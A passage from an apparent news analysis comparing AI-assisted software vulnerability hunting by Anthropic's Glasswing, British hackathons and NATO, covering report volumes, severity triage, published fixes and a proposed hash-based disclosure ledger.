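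It could deal with the most dangerous flaws first, but it would need to know which those are. If the reports came with severity ratings like Claude's, 64 of each month's 70 would be marked high or critical. The maintainers would agree with 36 of those ratings, which is still more flaws than they can handle. Removing duplicates would help more in some projects. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that repeated reports of the same flaws had made the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

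### How NATO compares

| | Glasswing | British hackathons | NATO's use of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches own software | Partners do; the ledger covers other people's | Yes, public code | Probably |
| Published findings | 37,966 possible flaws | 407 | None |
| Published fixes | 217 or 629, depending on the count | All critical ones, no total | None |
| Outside check | Security firms, for part | Not described | Not described |
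| Published cost | Up to $100 million in credits offered | £13,000 in tokens | Up to 300 billion tokens a month, no price |

NATO's biggest advantage is that it is reportedly using AI on its own systems. If NCIA finds a flaw in software it wrote, it can repair the flaw and install the new version itself. If the flaw is in a commercial product, NCIA still depends on the maker and could end up waiting in another organisation's queue of 300.

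The British case study would be the easier one to copy. It is short, covers a fixed period and reveals nothing useful to an attacker, yet it includes the number of findings, the cost and a frank account of the methods.

A ledger like Anthropic's could also work for NATO, with changes. NCIA could publish a hash for each confirmed flaw and mark the hash once the fix is running on its machines. Outsiders would see the number of flaws and how long the fixes took, but not where the flaws were. NATO could never publish descriptions of flaws in secret systems, so the public couldn't check that those hashes stood for real flaws, but an auditor with the right clearance could.
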